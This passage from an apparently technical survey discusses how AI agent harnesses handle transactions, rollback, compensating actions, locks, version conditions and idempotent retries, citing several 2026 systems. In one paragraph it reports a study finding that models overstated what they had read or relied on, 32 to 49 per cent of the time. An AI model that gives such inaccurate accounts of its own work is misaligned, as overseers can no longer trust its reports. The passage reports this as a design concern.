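*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends transactions to a whole task. It defines a transaction as a limited series of steps that takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system either restores the earlier state or compensates by taking further action to offset the steps already taken.

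A system can restore an earlier state only where it controls that state. *Cordon* (2026) promises this only for local data. It holds back actions that affect outside systems until it has checked the whole transaction against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. *Atomix* (2026) uses a booked trip to show how actions differ in whether they can be undone. The agent can get a refund for a held flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation e-mail.

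Compensation also depends on choosing the right compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system, for letting a language model find this action for each tool, because the model may choose a wrong one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

Deleting a published file doesn't help once an outsider has read it, so the harness should leave `publish_file` until late in the task. If the task also includes creating a PDF and e-mailing a link, the agent can create the PDF first, because it can delete the PDF later. The e-mail should come last, because if publication were refused, the recipients would have a dead link.

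When several agents share data, the system also needs a record of what each one relied on. *S-Bus* (2026) describes two agents that read the same text and prepare valid changes, after which one silently overwrites the other's work. Version conditions would prevent this only if they listed everything the agent read. The models' own reports are a poor source for that list. In the study, models overstated what they had used at a rate of 32 per cent when a model judged the reports and 49 per cent when people did. A harness can avoid relying on these reports by recording each read as it happens.

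### What these methods cost compared with a lock

A lock prevents conflicts by making everyone else wait. The other methods let people and agents continue, but some of their work may be wasted.

| Method | Who waits | What happens after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Lock for the whole task | Everyone who needs the same data, possibly for hours | No conflict, but a deadlock or a crash can block everyone |
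| Version condition | Nobody | The agent has to read and plan again |
| Short lease | Others, for a few seconds | An agent that is too late has to start again |
| Rule in one transaction | Others, usually for milliseconds | The store refuses the call |
| Holding the action | Whoever needs its result | The monitor discards the staged work and informs the agent |

Retries become a serious problem in long tasks. By the earlier formula, an attempt of length *w* avoids all relevant changes with probability exp(−*rw*), where *r* is their average rate, so the agent needs exp(*rw*) attempts on average. At one change an hour, that is 1.09 attempts for a five-minute task, 2.7 for a one-hour task and almost 3,000 for an eight-hour task. *CoAgent* concludes that locks and checks at the end of the task are both inadequate for agents.

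The harness can avoid most of these retries by rereading the few facts that matter just before the write, which reduces *w* to a few seconds, however long the rest of the task took. Testing the actual requirement instead of a version number also helps, because *r* then counts only changes that would make the write forbidden. Neither remedy helps if the agent's whole plan depends on the old facts. In one scenario in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same text. Both locking and a check at the end discarded the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had done the work.

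A retry can also repeat an action that succeeded. If the store writes the forecast but its reply gets lost, sending the call again might publish a second copy. The harness can prevent this by giving each call a unique number (an idempotency key) and reusing it for any retry. The store then matches the retry to the first call and returns the original result. That result is still correct if the colleague has let a partner into the folder since the first attempt, because the rule allowed the write at the time.
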